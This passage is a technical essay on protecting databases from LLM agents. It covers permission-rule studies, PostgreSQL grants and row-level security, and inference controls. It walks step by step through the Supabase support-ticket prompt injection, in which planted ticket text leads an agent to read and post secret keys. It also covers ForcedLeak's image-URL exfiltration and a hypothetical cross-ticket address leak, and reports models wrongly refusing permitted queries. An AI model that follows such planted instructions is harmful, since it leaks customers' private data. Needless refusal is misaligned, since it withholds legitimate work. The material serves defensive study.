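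Fei and colleagues also tried hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the model. The number of DeepSeek's queries that used forbidden columns fell from 495 to 245, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 69 to 144, presumably because it guessed the column names. Training on examples cut rule violations on Spider from 50% to under 6% for a Llama model specialised in SQL, but it also made the model too cautious, raising wrong refusals from zero to 20%.

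A small extra test, with 298 cases from five databases, covered row-level rules, such as limiting a role to one department or region. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2% of the cases and wrongly refused 9.2%.

The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better on all of this. But even at a 0.1% error rate, a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would have 10 errors a day, and attackers would look for the requests that cause them. Pedro and colleagues conclude that even specially trained models need privilege boundaries outside the model. Fei and colleagues also want the database to enforce the rules. They think a model that understands permissions can still help by looking for a permitted way to answer, or by explaining a refusal, where a simpler assistant would only get a database error.

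### EXECUTE covers the procedure but not its arguments

Suppose the shop leaves enforcement to the database and connects its support agent as shop_agent, a role with EXECUTE on three functions. Customer 7 asks about order 1042, which belongs to customer 8, and the agent calls get_order_status(1042). PostgreSQL checks whether shop_agent may execute that function. The role has that permission, so the agent receives "shipped".

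An EXECUTE grant specifies a function and the types of its arguments, but not their values. The agent can therefore look up any order, and can go through all of them if the shop numbers them in sequence. With add_ticket_reply, it can write on another customer's ticket. The third function, list_open_tickets, takes no arguments and returns every customer's tickets.

Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. A typical case is a web page that shows any invoice whose number someone types into the address bar. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, list it among several old vulnerabilities that return when a model fills in the parameters of a request. In their analysis, the flaw is usually in the software that should have checked the request, and the model gives an attacker a way to influence what that software receives.

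The missing check has to compare the order's customer with the person in the conversation, so the database needs to get that person's identity from a source the agent cannot control.

### Letting the connector supply the identity

With fixed-call access, the simplest repair is a function that takes two numbers, one of which comes from the connector. The administrator creates it as shop_api, in the same way as the first three functions:

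```sql
GRANT SELECT (customer_id) ON shop.orders TO shop_api;

CREATE FUNCTION agent_api.get_own_order_status(
  customer_id bigint, order_id bigint)
RETURNS text
LANGUAGE sql STABLE SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
BEGIN ATOMIC
  SELECT o.status FROM shop.orders AS o
  WHERE o.order_id = get_own_order_status.order_id
    AND o.customer_id = get_own_order_status.customer_id;
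END;

REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION
  agent_api.get_order_status(bigint) FROM shop_agent;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION
  agent_api.get_own_order_status(bigint, bigint) TO shop_agent;
```

The model's tool still has a single parameter, the order number. The connector takes the customer number from the shop's login session and sends both numbers to the database as separate values. If customer 7 asks about order 1042, which belongs to another customer, the function finds no matching row and returns nothing. It does the same for an order that doesn't exist, so the customer can't tell whether there is an order 1042.

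The ticket functions need the same condition. If a programmer forgets it in one of them, that function has the gap again, and PostgreSQL gives no warning.

This repair depends on the connector, because an agent with raw SQL access can call the new function itself with any customer number.

### Row-level security with a login for each user

Row-level security puts the condition on the table, where it applies to every query by the roles it covers. If the agent can run raw SQL, the condition has to use an identity that the agent's SQL cannot change, such as the name of the role that logged in to PostgreSQL.

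```sql
CREATE TABLE shop.agent_logins (
  login name PRIMARY KEY, customer_id bigint NOT NULL);
GRANT SELECT ON shop.agent_logins TO shop_api;

CREATE ROLE agent_7 LOGIN IN ROLE shop_agent;
INSERT INTO shop.agent_logins VALUES ('agent_7', 7);

ALTER TABLE shop.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON shop.orders FOR SELECT TO shop_api
  USING (customer_id = (SELECT l.customer_id
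                        FROM shop.agent_logins AS l
                        WHERE l.login = session_user));
```

The connector now logs in as agent_7 when it serves customer 7. As a member of shop_agent, the new role may call the same functions as before, and the original get_order_status needs no change:

1. The agent calls get_order_status(1042).
2. The function runs with the rights of shop_api, so the policy for shop_api applies.
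3. PostgreSQL adds the policy's condition to the function's query and looks up agent_7, which belongs to customer 7.
4. Order 1042 belongs to customer 8, so the function finds no row.

The policy has to use session_user, the role that logged in, because the function runs with definer's rights and current_user would return shop_api for every customer. The agent can't change session_user unless the connection originally logged in as a superuser, so the connector must log in as agent_7 directly. If it logged in as a superuser and then switched to agent_7, the agent could switch back.

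Row-level security also depends on who owns the functions. PostgreSQL does not apply it to a table's owner unless the administrator forces it to, and never applies it to superusers. If shop_admin owned both the tables and the functions, the functions would bypass the policy and return every order. Using a separate role, shop_api, which owns no tables, avoids this. PostgreSQL has also had bugs in row-level security, so an administrator still has to install updates.

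Enabling row-level security on a table immediately makes it appear empty to every other role that has no policy of its own, unless the role is exempt. The shop's staff website would show no orders until the administrator created a policy for its role.

Separate logins also stop the agent in one conversation from ending another customer's database sessions or reading their running statements. But a shop with a million customers would need a million roles, each with its own credentials, and the connector could not reuse one customer's open connection for the next. The arrangement works better for a few hundred employees. Some vendors' products avoid the extra roles by passing the user's identity to the database in a token.

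Row-level security also helps with an objection to fixed calls. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that limiting agents to predefined queries forces developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. An employee's assistant often has to answer questions nobody foresaw. The administrator can give the employee's login SELECT on the orders table and extend the policy to that login. The assistant can then write any query, and each one returns only the rows the employee may see. This setup gives up the other benefit of per-procedure grants, which is that they limit the agent to named operations.

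### Why a session setting fails under raw SQL access

Many web applications want row-level security without a role for each customer. They use one shared login and store the customer's number in a session setting, which the policy then reads:

```sql
USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id', true)::bigint)
```

With raw SQL access, this protects nothing:

1. The connector logs in as shop_agent and sets app.customer_id to 7.
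2. An attacker gets the agent to send a statement that sets it to 8, which any role may do.
3. The agent calls get_order_status(1042).
4. The policy compares the order's customer with 8, finds that they match and lets the row through.

As with the job board, the attacker makes a false claim of identity, but this time to the database instead of the model. Row-level security worked correctly, but the user number it checked was wrong. PostgreSQL, unlike SQL Server, cannot lock that number, and a filter in the connector may miss a way to change it, as AWS's did.

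With fixed calls, a session setting is safe because the agent has no way to change it. The connector should set it inside the same transaction as each call and limit it to that transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.customer_id', $1, true);
SELECT agent_api.get_order_status($2);
COMMIT;
```

The last argument of set_config makes PostgreSQL discard the value when the transaction ends. Otherwise, the value could stay on a shared connection, and if the connector then failed to set a new one, the next customer would see the previous customer's orders.

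For the web shop, fixed calls that take the customer number from the connector are enough for everyday use. A policy that reads a session setting is a useful second check because it still filters the rows if a programmer forgets the filter condition in one of the functions.

The shop should put a similar policy on the tickets table, covering both reading and updating. It would stop the agent from replying to another customer's ticket. It would also keep other customers' text out of the conversation, so an instruction planted in one customer's ticket could not reach another customer's agent. An agent that works for the support staff gets no such protection, because the staff have to read every ticket.

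## The Supabase support-ticket demonstration

An AI agent that helps support staff has to read messages from strangers. In mid-2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, showed how one support ticket could make such an agent leak a table of secrets. The database was part of a test project on Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers and publishes an MCP connector for those databases.

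General Analysis staged the attack as a demonstration, setting up the database, writing the ticket and playing every role. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reported a data leak through the connector.

### From a ticket to a table of secrets

The test application was a help desk. According to Tansive, which makes software for controlling agents, it had one table for tickets, one for their messages, and one, integration_tokens, for secret keys to other services. Customers and support staff used restricted roles. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the developer's agent used service_role, a Supabase role exempt from row-level security.

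1. The attacker opened a ticket as an ordinary customer. Its text was addressed to the developer's AI agent and told it to read integration_tokens and post the contents in the same ticket.
2. A developer asked the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent sent a query for the tickets, and the attacker's text entered the model's context with the results.
4. The model followed the text and sent a query for integration_tokens. PostgreSQL allowed it, because service_role may read every table.
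5. The agent inserted the keys into the ticket as a new message.
6. The attacker opened the ticket and read them.

General Analysis wrote that service_role bypasses row-level security, while Supabase replied that the connector does not bypass it and that the rules stay fully enforced. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the rules applied to the customer, who never saw the secrets table, but not to the developer's connection, which logged in under an exempt role. Row-level security also worked as intended in step 6, since customers are supposed to see the messages in their own tickets.

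### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A few weeks earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had warned more generally, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), that an attacker can steal data when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to text that the attacker controls, and a way to send information out. In most known cases, the user had created this combination by installing several connectors. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that here a single connector provided all three. The private data was in integration_tokens, the untrusted text was the ticket, and the agent could send data out because it had permission to insert a row.

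Supabase's connector already had a read-only mode, which would have blocked step 5. Willison credited the company for recommending it but still saw an enormous risk in a read-only connection, and asked for much blunter warnings. In that mode the agent can still read the secrets, and it usually has ways to send them out other than writing to the database.

ForcedLeak, an attack on the customer database Salesforce, leaked data without writing to a table. The attacker submitted instructions through a public contact form. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the entry, the agent looked up sensitive records and put them into the address of an image, and the request for that image carried the data to an outside server. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes the case in its account of a study by Noma Security, which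 examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and other agent add-ons. Half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data. Supabase's combination of capabilities was therefore common, although the figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

Specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise that no single component should have all three capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026).

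### What Supabase changed

Supabase first disputed the setup, arguing that no security team would approve an agent with full rights on a live database. It then accepted that many of its customers have no security team and build their apps directly on the live database.

Supabase had added several safeguards. The connector wraps query results in a warning that tells the model not to follow instructions in the data, and Supabase tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It also experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Supabase said these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its documentation now describes much the same ticket attack and calls the wrapping "not foolproof".

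The company mainly advises connecting an agent to a development copy with invented or disguised records, and never to production data. This removes the private data and is good advice for a programmer building an app, but a shop whose agent answers real customers can't follow it.

Supabase also recommends that a person approve each tool call. It warns that people get tired of approving calls, and that an attacker may push the part of a call that would reveal the attack off the visible screen.

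The connector's read-only mode runs the agent's SQL as a read-only PostgreSQL user, so the database enforces the limit. Supabase recommends this mode, but it applies only if the connector's URL includes the setting. Supabase's setup page adds it.

In October 2025 Supabase began hosting the connector itself. A client then received either all permissions or none, as Supabase (2025) conceded in the launch post. Two additions in 2026 gave finer control:

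- From 10 August 2026 a small group of users could create access tokens limited to certain projects and permissions. These tokens did not work with the connector at first, according to Supabase (2026). They do now, and Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each tool requires.
- Since late August 2026, companies on the larger plans can manage the connection centrally for Anthropic's Claude, and each employee's agent gets only the projects and permissions that the employee already has, as Supabase (2026) announced.

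Scoped tokens control which tools the agent may call, but their permissions cannot be set for individual tables. The tool that accepts any SQL needs only read permission for the database, so a token that lets an agent query the tickets does not by itself protect the integration_tokens table.

### The same ticket against the shop's role

Suppose the web shop's support staff use an agent connected as shop_agent, which can call get_order_status, list_open_tickets and add_ticket_reply. An attacker, customer 8, opens ticket 501 with instructions to fetch the payment tokens. If the agent has raw SQL access and queries the token table, PostgreSQL returns the error "permission denied for schema shop". If it can make only the three fixed calls, it has no tool for querying the table. The three functions cannot return a token because their owner, shop_api, has no rights on that table. The grants stop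 the original attack at step 4.

The attacker then asks for something the agent is allowed to read. Customer 7 has an open ticket (number 502) about a late parcel and has typed a new address and telephone number into it.

1. An employee asks the agent to go through the open tickets.
2. The agent calls list_open_tickets(). The role has EXECUTE on it, so PostgreSQL returns both tickets.
3. The model follows the instructions in ticket 501 and calls add_ticket_reply, with 501 as the ticket number and the text of ticket 502 as the reply. The role has EXECUTE on this function too. The ticket is open and the reply is shorter than 4,000 characters, so the update succeeds.
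4. Customer 8 opens ticket 501 on the shop's website and reads customer 7's address.

The agent routinely makes both calls for legitimate reasons, so a log of this conversation would look normal unless someone read the reply and recognised whose address it was. The shop had withheld the customers table and its address column from the agent, but column grants have no effect on what people type into a message.

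The leak can extend beyond one ticket. The listing returns up to 100 tickets, and the function sets no limit on the number of replies. If the tickets average 500 characters, the whole list fits into 13 replies.

PostgreSQL checks each call separately and keeps no record of what the role has already read. A grant of three functions is therefore a grant of every sequence of those functions. An administrator can look for dangerous sequences by sorting the functions according to Willison's ingredients:

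| Function | Private data | Untrusted text | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_order_status | Any customer's order status | No | No |
| list_open_tickets | Any customer's messages | Yes | No |
| add_ticket_reply | No | No | Yes, the customer reads the reply |

No single function has all three ingredients, but the role does. Untrusted text and permission to write can be enough for other kinds of harm, even without access to secrets. For example, a planted instruction can make the agent write to ticket 502 and tell customer 7, in the shop's name, to pay again on a fraudulent website.

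If the agent served only the logged-in customer, the shop could bind every call to that customer, and ticket 502 would never appear. The staff's agent needs another solution.

### Separate sessions for reading and writing

The shop can give the right to reply to a different role:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_reply LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 10;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA agent_api TO shop_reply;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION
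  agent_api.add_ticket_reply(bigint, text) FROM shop_agent;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION
  agent_api.add_ticket_reply(bigint, text) TO shop_reply;
```

These commands only help if each connection is used in a separate conversation. If one model uses both connections in the same conversation, the text of ticket 502 passes from one role to the other through the model's context.

In the session that lists tickets, the agent connects as shop_agent, with read-only access to everything. It can tell an employee which tickets look urgent. Its answers should appear as plain text, because a window that loads images would let data leak out the same way it did in ForcedLeak.

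The employee answers a ticket in a new session, where the agent connects as shop_reply. This session needs one more function, which returns a single ticket. The connector, not the model, supplies the ticket number for both reading and replying. When the agent works on ticket 501, its context contains the attacker's text and nobody else's, so the agent has nothing to leak if it follows the planted instruction. The instruction can still make the agent write a foolish reply or promise a refund, but only to the attacker.

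This depends on fixed calls, since an agent with raw SQL access could pass any ticket number.

The drawback is that an agent that sees one ticket at a time won't detect that twenty customers are describing the same fault. The listing session can detect this, but it can't write to those customers.

### Six design patterns

Separate sessions apply a wider principle. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They don't expect a general-purpose agent built on current models to meet this standard, so each of their six design patterns limits what the agent can do.

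The table applies the patterns to the two attacks. The last two columns are inferences from how each pattern works.

| Pattern | How it works | Stops the original attack? | Stops copying between tickets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Yes | Yes |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads any data | Yes | Only if the plan includes no reply |
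| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each item and returns a restricted answer | Yes | Yes |
| Dual model | A model with tools never sees untrusted text; a model without tools processes it | Yes | Only if the second model gets one ticket at a time |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the data | Yes | As above |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | No | No |

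Planning ahead defeats the original attack because the developer had only asked for a list of tickets. The plan would contain one query, and nothing in the results could add another. But if an employee asks the agent to read the open tickets and answer number 501, the plan includes a reply, and planted text can still alter the reply's content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this risk, using the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss, where a malicious calendar entry can change the message but not the recipient.

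Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, in which the model with tools handles untrusted text only through labels. It might have the other model draft an answer to ticket 501 and store it under a label such as `$DRAFT`, then call `add_ticket_reply` with that label. Ordinary software replaces the label with the text when the call runs, so the model that chooses the calls never reads it. The draft can contain another customer's address only if the drafting model received that customer's ticket, so the division by ticket matters here too.

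Writing a program takes the same idea further. Supabase suggests one such system, CaMeL, to companies that run the whole agent themselves.

Map-reduce would restore some of the lost overview. A separate model reads each ticket and may return only one of a few categories, such as "late parcel" or "broken website". Ordinary software rejects any other answer and counts the valid ones. An attacker can still get ticket 501 put in the wrong category, but anyone could do that by writing a misleading ticket.

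Context minimisation fails in both columns because it defends against a malicious user. In the paper's example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software removes the customer's words before the model writes the quotation. In the ticket attacks, the harmful text is in the data, which stays in the model's context.

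### Data flow control inside the database

The patterns all change the agent. Researchers at Columbia University have proposed changing the database instead, using what they call data flow control, which lets an administrator write rules about where data may go as well as who may read it. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* presented an early version in December 2025, and *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) followed in June with a fuller policy language and an enforcement program called Passant.

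A policy has up to five parts. SOURCE names the tables whose data it protects, and the optional SINK names a table that a query writes to. DIMENSION brings in other tables for reference, such as a list of managers. CONSTRAINT states a condition on the input rows behind each output row. ON FAIL specifies what happens otherwise: REMOVE drops the offending row and KILL cancels the query, or the administrator can supply another function. For the shop, this policy would prevent any row of a result from mixing two customers' tickets:

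```
SOURCE tickets
CONSTRAINT UNIQUE tickets.customer_id
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The condition refers to a row's provenance, meaning the input rows it came from. Provenance is written as an algebraic expression in which multiplication joins rows that were needed together and addition lists alternatives or rows that a total combines. If row t₁ of one table matches rows s₁ and s₂ of another and the query adds up the matches, the total has the provenance t₁·s₁ + t₁·s₂. A database may add up the second table's rows first to save time, which gives t₁·(s₁ + s₂). The answer is the same, but a policy that counted symbols would get four from the first expression and three from the second. The policy language avoids this by multiplying out the brackets and treating provenance as a collection of products.

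Recording provenance in full is slow. Summers puts the cost at anything from 20% to a 10,000-fold slowdown. Passant avoids recording it by rewriting each query so that the database checks the condition along the way. Suppose an agent asks how many tickets there are on each subject:

```sql
SELECT subject, count(*) FROM tickets GROUP BY subject;
```

Under the policy above, the database would receive something like this:

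```sql
SELECT subject, n FROM (
  SELECT subject, count(*) AS n,
         count(DISTINCT customer_id) AS customers
  FROM tickets GROUP BY subject) AS q
WHERE customers = 1;
```

While counting, the inner query also computes a number that the outer query uses to filter out rows but does not return.

Summers measured the overhead with TPC-H, a standard set of analytical queries. On the database DuckDB, the main method slowed every query tested by less than 10%, except one whose EXISTS condition Passant had to rewrite as a join. Across five engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, the average overhead was about zero. A method that recorded provenance by rewriting queries slowed two queries by between 2,000% and 75,000%. The test policy was simple and removed no rows. Removing no rows should be the least favourable case for speed, but more complicated conditions could slow queries further.

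Checking many policies need not take more work than checking one. If a million users each set a minimum for the same quantity, any value that meets the highest minimum meets them all, so Passant checks only that one. In another test, Summers ran 1,000 updates that moved records between stages of a process, 30% of them forbidden. Passant and the language model GPT-5.2 both judged every update correctly, but Passant was about a hundred times faster. The test was small and had no attacker, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would stay correct under attack.

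The method covers only queries whose results can't shrink when someone adds data, which excludes negation and recursion. An agent with raw SQL access can easily write excluded queries, so the operator would have to reject them. Rewriting incoming queries also doesn't change the code inside stored procedures, so a programmer would have to apply the policy to a function like add_ticket_reply when creating it.

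### When the data has passed through a model

Data flow control could stop some copying between tickets. Suppose an agent had direct rights on the tickets table and used one SQL statement to append the text of ticket 502 to the replies of ticket 501. This policy would cancel the statement:

```
SOURCE tickets AS t1
SINK tickets AS t2
CONSTRAINT t1.customer_id = t2.customer_id
ON FAIL KILL
```

The new reply has ticket 502 in its provenance, and that ticket belongs to customer 7, while the changed row belongs to customer 8.

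In the attack on the shop, however, the text leaves the database in one query and comes back in another. In between, it passes through the model, which may shorten it, translate it or mix it with other text. It returns as a string in a statement, like any reply an employee might have typed. The only ticket in the update's provenance is 501 itself, so both sides of the condition give customer 8 and the policy permits the update.

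Summers limits the 2026 system to single queries and leaves sequences of agent actions to future work. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* suggests starting with conditions that, once violated, stay violated regardless of later queries. Tools outside the database are harder still, because each would have to report where its data came from in a form the others could use.

That paper also includes a policy against prompt injection itself. Every table gets a "sanitized" column, which is false for anything a user or an agent has written until some check sets it to true. The policy drops every result row that draws on unsanitized data, so planted text never reaches the model. This may suit an agent that reads a product catalogue, but a support agent has to read what customers have just written. The policy would either hide every new ticket or rely on a check that recognises malicious instructions in ordinary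 language, and no such check is reliable.

One of the shop's two cruder options is to replace the free text in add_ticket_reply with the number of a standard reply. With sixteen standard replies, each call can carry at most four bits of information, so spelling out an address would take dozens of odd-looking messages. But the agent could no longer write a personal answer.

The other option is a rule in the connector that blocks replies for the rest of a session once the agent has received text from more than one customer. The rule applies regardless of what the model did with the text. Summers objects that coarse restrictions of this kind also forbid safe actions, and this one would block many harmless replies. For a support desk that is a minor inconvenience, since an employee can open a new session and answer the ticket there.

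## Working out protected values from permitted answers

In the attacks on the support desk, the agent passed on text that it should have kept to itself. A customer's data can also get out when no answer contains any single customer's record. Suppose the staff's agent should answer questions about sales, while each customer's spending stays private. A programmer adds a town column to the customers table, lets shop_api read it along with the order totals, and writes a fourth function that reports only on groups of at least five customers:

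```sql
CREATE FUNCTION agent_api.spending_summary(
  town text, max_customer_id bigint)
RETURNS TABLE (customers bigint, spending numeric)
LANGUAGE sql STABLE SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
BEGIN ATOMIC
  SELECT count(DISTINCT c.customer_id), sum(o.total)
  FROM shop.customers AS c
  JOIN shop.orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
  WHERE c.town = spending_summary.town
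    AND c.customer_id <= spending_summary.max_customer_id
  HAVING count(DISTINCT c.customer_id) >= 5;
END;
```

The shop numbers its customers in the order they sign up, so staff can use the second argument to leave out newer customers. The function returns nothing for a group of fewer than five.

### Two totals and a subtraction

Anna is the newest customer in the town of Elmford, and the label on her parcel shows her customer number, 9301. An employee who has seen the label, but has no right to see what she spends, asks the agent for two totals:

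| Customers in Elmford | Count | Spending (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers up to 9301 | 12 | 4,800 |
| Numbers up to 9300 | 11 | 4,150 |

Anna has therefore spent 650 euros. PostgreSQL allows both calls because the role has EXECUTE on the function and both groups are well above the minimum. The same subtraction works for every customer in Elmford except the first five, and an agent could repeat it for every town.

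*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) explains why access controls don't prevent this kind of inference. Even controls that track where data came from have "no notion of a history of information already given out". *Data Security* (Denning and Denning) accordingly treats inference controls, which stop people from deducing confidential values from a series of statistics, as separate from access controls and flow controls.

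### Trackers

Raising the minimum from five to twelve would block the second call in Elmford, but not in a city with 4,000 customers, where the two groups would have 4,000 and 3,999 members.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed how general the problem is in *The Tracker*. They studied databases of n records that answer a question about a group only if it has at least k and at most n − k members. The upper limit is needed because subtracting the total for everyone but Anna from the total for everyone again gives Anna's value. A tracker is a condition that lets someone calculate a forbidden statistic from permitted ones.

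The simpler kind, which Schlörer had discovered earlier, is the individual tracker. The attacker splits a description that fits only one person into two parts, A and B, and takes "A but not B" as the tracker T. If q(X) is the count or total for the records that meet condition X, then

q(A and B) = q(A) − q(T).

For Anna, A is "lives in Elmford" and B is "has a number above 9300". If the groups are too small, the attacker can pad them with irrelevant records. A shop's customers can create these records by placing orders. In a village with one genuine customer, an attacker could open four accounts, place a cheap order from each, ask for the village's total and subtract the four orders to get the genuine customer's total.

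An individual tracker works for one person and requires some knowledge of that person, while a general tracker works for the whole database. Denning and colleagues demonstrate a general tracker, "male", on an invented college with 12 employees, where k is 2 and Dodd is the only female professor of computer science.

1. The men's salaries total $104,000 and the women's $90,000, which makes $194,000 for everyone.
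2. The salaries of all employees who are male or a female computer science professor total $119,000.
3. The salaries of all who are female or a female computer science professor total $90,000.
4. The groups in steps 2 and 3 together count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so Dodd earns 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = $15,000.

As a formula, for any group C that is too small to ask about:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

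For this to work with every such group, T has to match at least 2k and at most n − 2k records. That way, adding fewer than k records to those that match T, or to those that don't, never exceeds the upper limit. A similar formula works for groups that are too large.

These conditions are easy to meet. In a shop with 12,000 customers and a minimum group size of five (k = 5), any group of between 10 and 11,990 customers is a general tracker. One is certain to exist if the available filters can divide the customers into 2k + 1 classes, which here means eleven towns. To rule out general trackers by size alone, the shop would have to refuse every group of 3,000 or fewer. Even then, a pair of conditions can replace a general tracker until k passes a third of the database. Individual trackers usually exist beyond that point, even though the agent could then report on hardly anything.

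The method needs exact answers, data that stay the same during the attack, and some freedom to combine conditions. The shop's function doesn't accept "or", so the general tracker can't be used on it directly. But Denning and colleagues thought restricting the conditions was unpromising, because an attacker can often work out the answer to a complicated question by adding and subtracting the answers to simple ones.

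### Many slightly inaccurate answers

Since trackers need exact answers, the shop might round its totals to the nearest hundred. The employee would then see 4,800 and 4,200, and could still work out that Anna has spent between 500 and 700 euros.

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that small errors in a database's answers do not, in general, protect secret values from an attacker who can ask enough questions. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, set out the result for a database that holds one secret yes-or-no value for each of n people, such as whether a customer has ever missed a payment. The attacker knows everything else about these people and asks how many in various groups have a "yes". Each answer may be wrong by up to αn, where α is a fraction such as 5%.

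In the first version of the attack, the attacker asks about every possible group and then picks any list of secrets that is consistent with all the answers. That list is wrong for at most 4αn people. If it were wrong for more, then more than 2αn of the mistakes would go in the same direction, say a "no" that should be a "yes". The attacker has asked about the group of exactly those people, and for that group the true count and the list's count would differ by more than 2αn. That is impossible, because both counts are within αn of the answer the attacker received.

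With 20 customers and answers that are off by at most one, an attacker who asks about a million questions can work out the right secret for at least 16 of the customers. The number of questions doubles with each additional customer, so this version of the attack is impractical for a large database.

The second version needs only a number of random questions roughly proportional to n, and it finds the list using linear programming, a standard optimisation method. But the answers must be more accurate, with errors well below the square root of n. With 10,000 customers, the square root is 100, and if the counts are off by no more than ten, the attack recovers the secrets of all but something on the order of a hundred people.

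The attack also requires sufficiently varied questions. Combinations of a few ordinary attributes, such as town, age group and product bought, provide enough variety. The shop's present function offers little more than a cut-off on the customer number, which is too limited for the second version of the attack, but each filter a programmer adds makes the attack more feasible.

Cohen and colleagues report that some of them reconstructed data from Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent such reconstruction. The US Census Bureau carried out a much larger reconstruction in 2018, which led it to change how it protected the 2020 census. Cohen and colleagues also warn that larger errors in a database's answers are not enough by themselves to protect the data. If a database answered every question from a random half of its records, the errors would be large enough to defeat the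 reconstruction, but the answers might still reveal everything about the people in that half.

### Fixed reports

Dorothy Denning pointed out that all these attacks depend on the user's control over what to query. The most direct defence is to remove that control. The shop could replace spending_summary with a function that takes no arguments and returns one table of spending by town, omitting towns with fewer than five customers.

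If the function computed the table afresh at each call, an employee who knew that Anna was about to order could call it before and after, and the difference would be the value of her order. The shop should compute the table once a month and store it. Even then, if the table held running totals and Anna were the only Elmford customer to order in October, the rise in Elmford's total since September would reveal how much she spent. Each table should therefore cover only one month's orders, and only customers who ordered in that month should count towards the minimum. The tables also mustn't overlap, because if only one town's figure were left out, an employee could work it out by subtracting the other towns' figures from the regional total.

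Denning and colleagues mention a slightly more flexible arrangement in which the administrator divides the records into fixed blocks and every answer covers whole blocks. Someone who combines the answers can learn nothing more detailed than the total for one block.

Like any fixed call, such a report gives staff less flexibility. That is acceptable for routine sales figures, and this defence takes the least work to build.

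### Query auditing

If staff need to choose their own filters, the function can log its answers and check each new question against the log. For totals, the check uses linear algebra. It treats each answer as an equation in the customers' unknown amounts, and the function rejects a question if its answer, combined with earlier ones, would determine one person's amount. For example, after giving the total for twelve Elmford customers, it would reject a question about the total for eleven of them, because subtracting one total from the other gives the twelfth customer's amount.

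Such a log has to cover everyone who uses the agent, because two employees could each ask for one total and combine them. As the log grows, the function refuses more harmless questions, and which ones it refuses depends on who asked first. The exact check also permits answers that nearly disclose a value. For example, if it permits the combined spending of two customers, either customer can subtract their own spending to learn the other's.

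An agent with raw SQL access can also erase the log entry for a call. It opens a transaction, calls the function, reads the answer and rolls the transaction back, and PostgreSQL removes the entry as part of the rollback. With fixed calls, the connector can commit the entry before it returns the answer to the agent.

*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to do the auditing itself. The model reads the privacy rules, the earlier questions and the new one, and then either writes SQL or refuses. A rule might forbid learning which students have a learning disability, for example, but an attacker could get around it by asking for all the students and then for those without one. The test set has 540 conversations covering nine such patterns, and the trained model did better than larger general-purpose ones. This approach can catch inferences that are hard to express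 as equations, but if an attacker spreads the questions over separate conversations, the model may have no history to examine.

### Noise and a privacy budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect an answer. A randomised procedure M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set S of possible answers,

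Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.5, no answer can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with Anna in the data as without her. An attacker who was 50% sure she was a customer could become at most 62% sure from one answer.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. As *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) explains, the scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the result, divided by ε. One person changes a count by 1. Spending has no natural maximum, so the shop has to set one. If it counts at most 1,000 euros per customer, the scale is 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000 euros, which is also the average size of the error.

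| Group | True total | Average error | Error as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 customers in Elmford | 4,800 | 2,000 | 42% |
| All 12,000 customers | 4,800,000 | 2,000 | 0.04% |

The subtraction no longer works, because the difference between the two Elmford totals is still 650 on average but now has a standard deviation of 4,000. The total for the whole shop is almost as good as before, but the Elmford total is useless. This is unavoidable, because a total for twelve people accurate to within a few euros would reveal a lot about each of them.

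An attacker can average out the noise by repeating the question. The average of 10,000 answers would typically be off by only about 20 euros, and an agent can make that many calls in an hour. Returning the same noisy answer to the same question doesn't help much if the attacker can find many slightly different questions. The ε values of separate answers add up, so after two answers at ε = 0.5 the attacker could be up to 73% sure, and after ten up to 99%.

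A privacy budget caps that sum. Once the answers have used it up, the function has to refuse further questions. With a budget of 5, the shop gets ten totals at this noise level, or five calls if each one also returns a count with the same ε. Anyone who can make the agent ask questions can use up the budget for everybody else. Renewing the budget every month would keep the service running, but the privacy losses on the same data would keep adding up.

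*Privacy-Preserving Cohort Analytics for Personalized Health Platforms* (2026) proposes limiting privacy loss to 0.1 a day for each group of users and 10 a year for the whole platform. If the losses were simply added, one group that used its full daily allowance would reach the yearly limit in 100 days. The design instead uses more refined formulas, which give lower totals over many queries.

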